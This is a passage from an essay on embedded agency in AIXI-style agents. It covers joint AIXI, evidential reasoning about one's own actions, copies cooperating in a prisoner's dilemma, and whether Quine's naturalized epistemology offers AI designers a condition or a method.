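AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given and explain only the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study what they consider the most direct way to embed AIXI, which is to make the hypotheses explain the actions too. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts as one sequence. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

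When an agent's model of the world includes the agent itself, its own choice becomes evidence about the world. Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In the first, the agent presses a button 90 percent of the time and always gets a reward, whether it presses or not. In the second, it presses 10 percent of the time and never gets a reward. If it presses, the first universe becomes nine times as likely as the second, so it expects a reward with probability 0.9. If it doesn't press, the probability is 0.1. So it presses, although the button does nothing in either universe. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Standard AIXI doesn't treat its own action as evidence, so it would give a reward a probability of 0.5 whether it pressed or not.

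Joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its hypothesis space, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They test joint AIXI in the simplest environment they can think of, which returns each action as the reward. If ordinary AIXI's prior gives this environment a weight of 1/1,000, the total probability it assigns to the correct series of rewards never falls below 1/1,000, however long the series. But for joint AIXI's predictor, some series of actions drives that total towards zero. No computer could generate this series, but the failure is still surprising, because the predictor only has to repeat the bit it has just seen.

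They also show that if the designer rescales the predictor's probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, it eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic computable environment almost perfectly, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with an element of chance. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure, so it may behave well in ordinary environments.

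Because rescaling fixes the failure, the lost probability must have been going to the possibility that the history would end, not to the wrong reward. The original predictor keeps assigning probability to that ending, even though the interaction never stops. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret this as the probability that the agent will die. Rescaling removes it and gives the designer a guarantee about learning, but it also removes the agent's only representation of death, which brings back the anvil problem.

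An earlier design, Self-AIXI, is also uncertain about its own policy, but it treats the policy and the environment as independent. In the button example, it would learn nothing from its own action about which universe it was in. Meulemans and colleagues drop the independence assumption, with the benefit that their agents can treat what they learn about themselves as evidence about others, and vice versa.

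The main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI. With standard payoffs, each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who regards the other's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. An agent that knows it is playing its copy expects the copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

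Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple universes encourages this kind of reasoning. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse most of the first agent's program for the second. So under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. The team also uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet the grain-of-truth condition while considering every computable universe. These agents can predict each other consistently, even though each is predicting the other's predictions. In the long run, each comes close to the best policy given its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with everyone else's.

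The team suggest that these agents are a good theoretical model of current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and percepts together. Unlike AIXI, these agents can also represent part of what it means to be damaged, because a hypothesis that covers an agent's actions can imply that after a certain event those actions will no longer follow the agent's plans. But the agent still learns from a stream of percepts and actions in a format fixed in advance. The anvil and the processor appear in its evidence only through their effects on that stream, and an oracle that no engineer could build keeps the predictions consistent.

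### Condition or method

None of this seems to come from Quine. Orseau and Ring cite two philosophy encyclopedia articles, on dualism and physicalism, but not Quine. Wyeth and Hutter cite technical work and don't cite him either. In their introduction, Meulemans and colleagues discuss philosophers such as David Lewis and Wolfgang Spohn for their work on rational choice.

His essay does state a condition for a solution. The investigator's position in the world is just like her subject's, so a reasoner should not give itself a place in its picture of the world that nothing else in the picture could have. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved that AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it survives, because each step it survives rules out programs that would have stopped by then. A woman of seventy has also survived every day so far, but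 she doesn't conclude that she is probably immortal, because she has seen other people die and knows that she is like them. Bensinger gives the same explanation of how people learn such things, and says that AIXI cannot learn them this way because it cannot count itself as one mind among many.

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues come closest by this test, since they reason from other agents to themselves. But they rely on similarity in behavior, whereas a woman who expects to die relies on her body being similar to other people's.

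Quine offers no method for meeting the condition. He says only that his investigator "appreciates" that she is like her subject, and he had no need to explain how, because anyone reading the essay could already do it. The essay contains nothing that could serve as a reflective oracle or a prior over universes. Bensinger reached much the same condition by asking what was wrong with AIXI, so a designer could learn it without reading Quine.

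Quine's modest standard might be useful to a designer of AI agents. He wanted an understanding of knowers that was as good as the rest of science and no better. A rough, partial self-model could meet that standard, just as a person can avoid falling anvils without being able to predict her own next thought. AIXI and the formal models that followed it have a much stricter standard, because their guarantees require the initial hypotheses to include the true universe, with the reasoner in it. A designer who settled for Quine's standard would have to give up those guarantees or find others that hold even when all of the reasoner's hypotheses about itself are incomplete.
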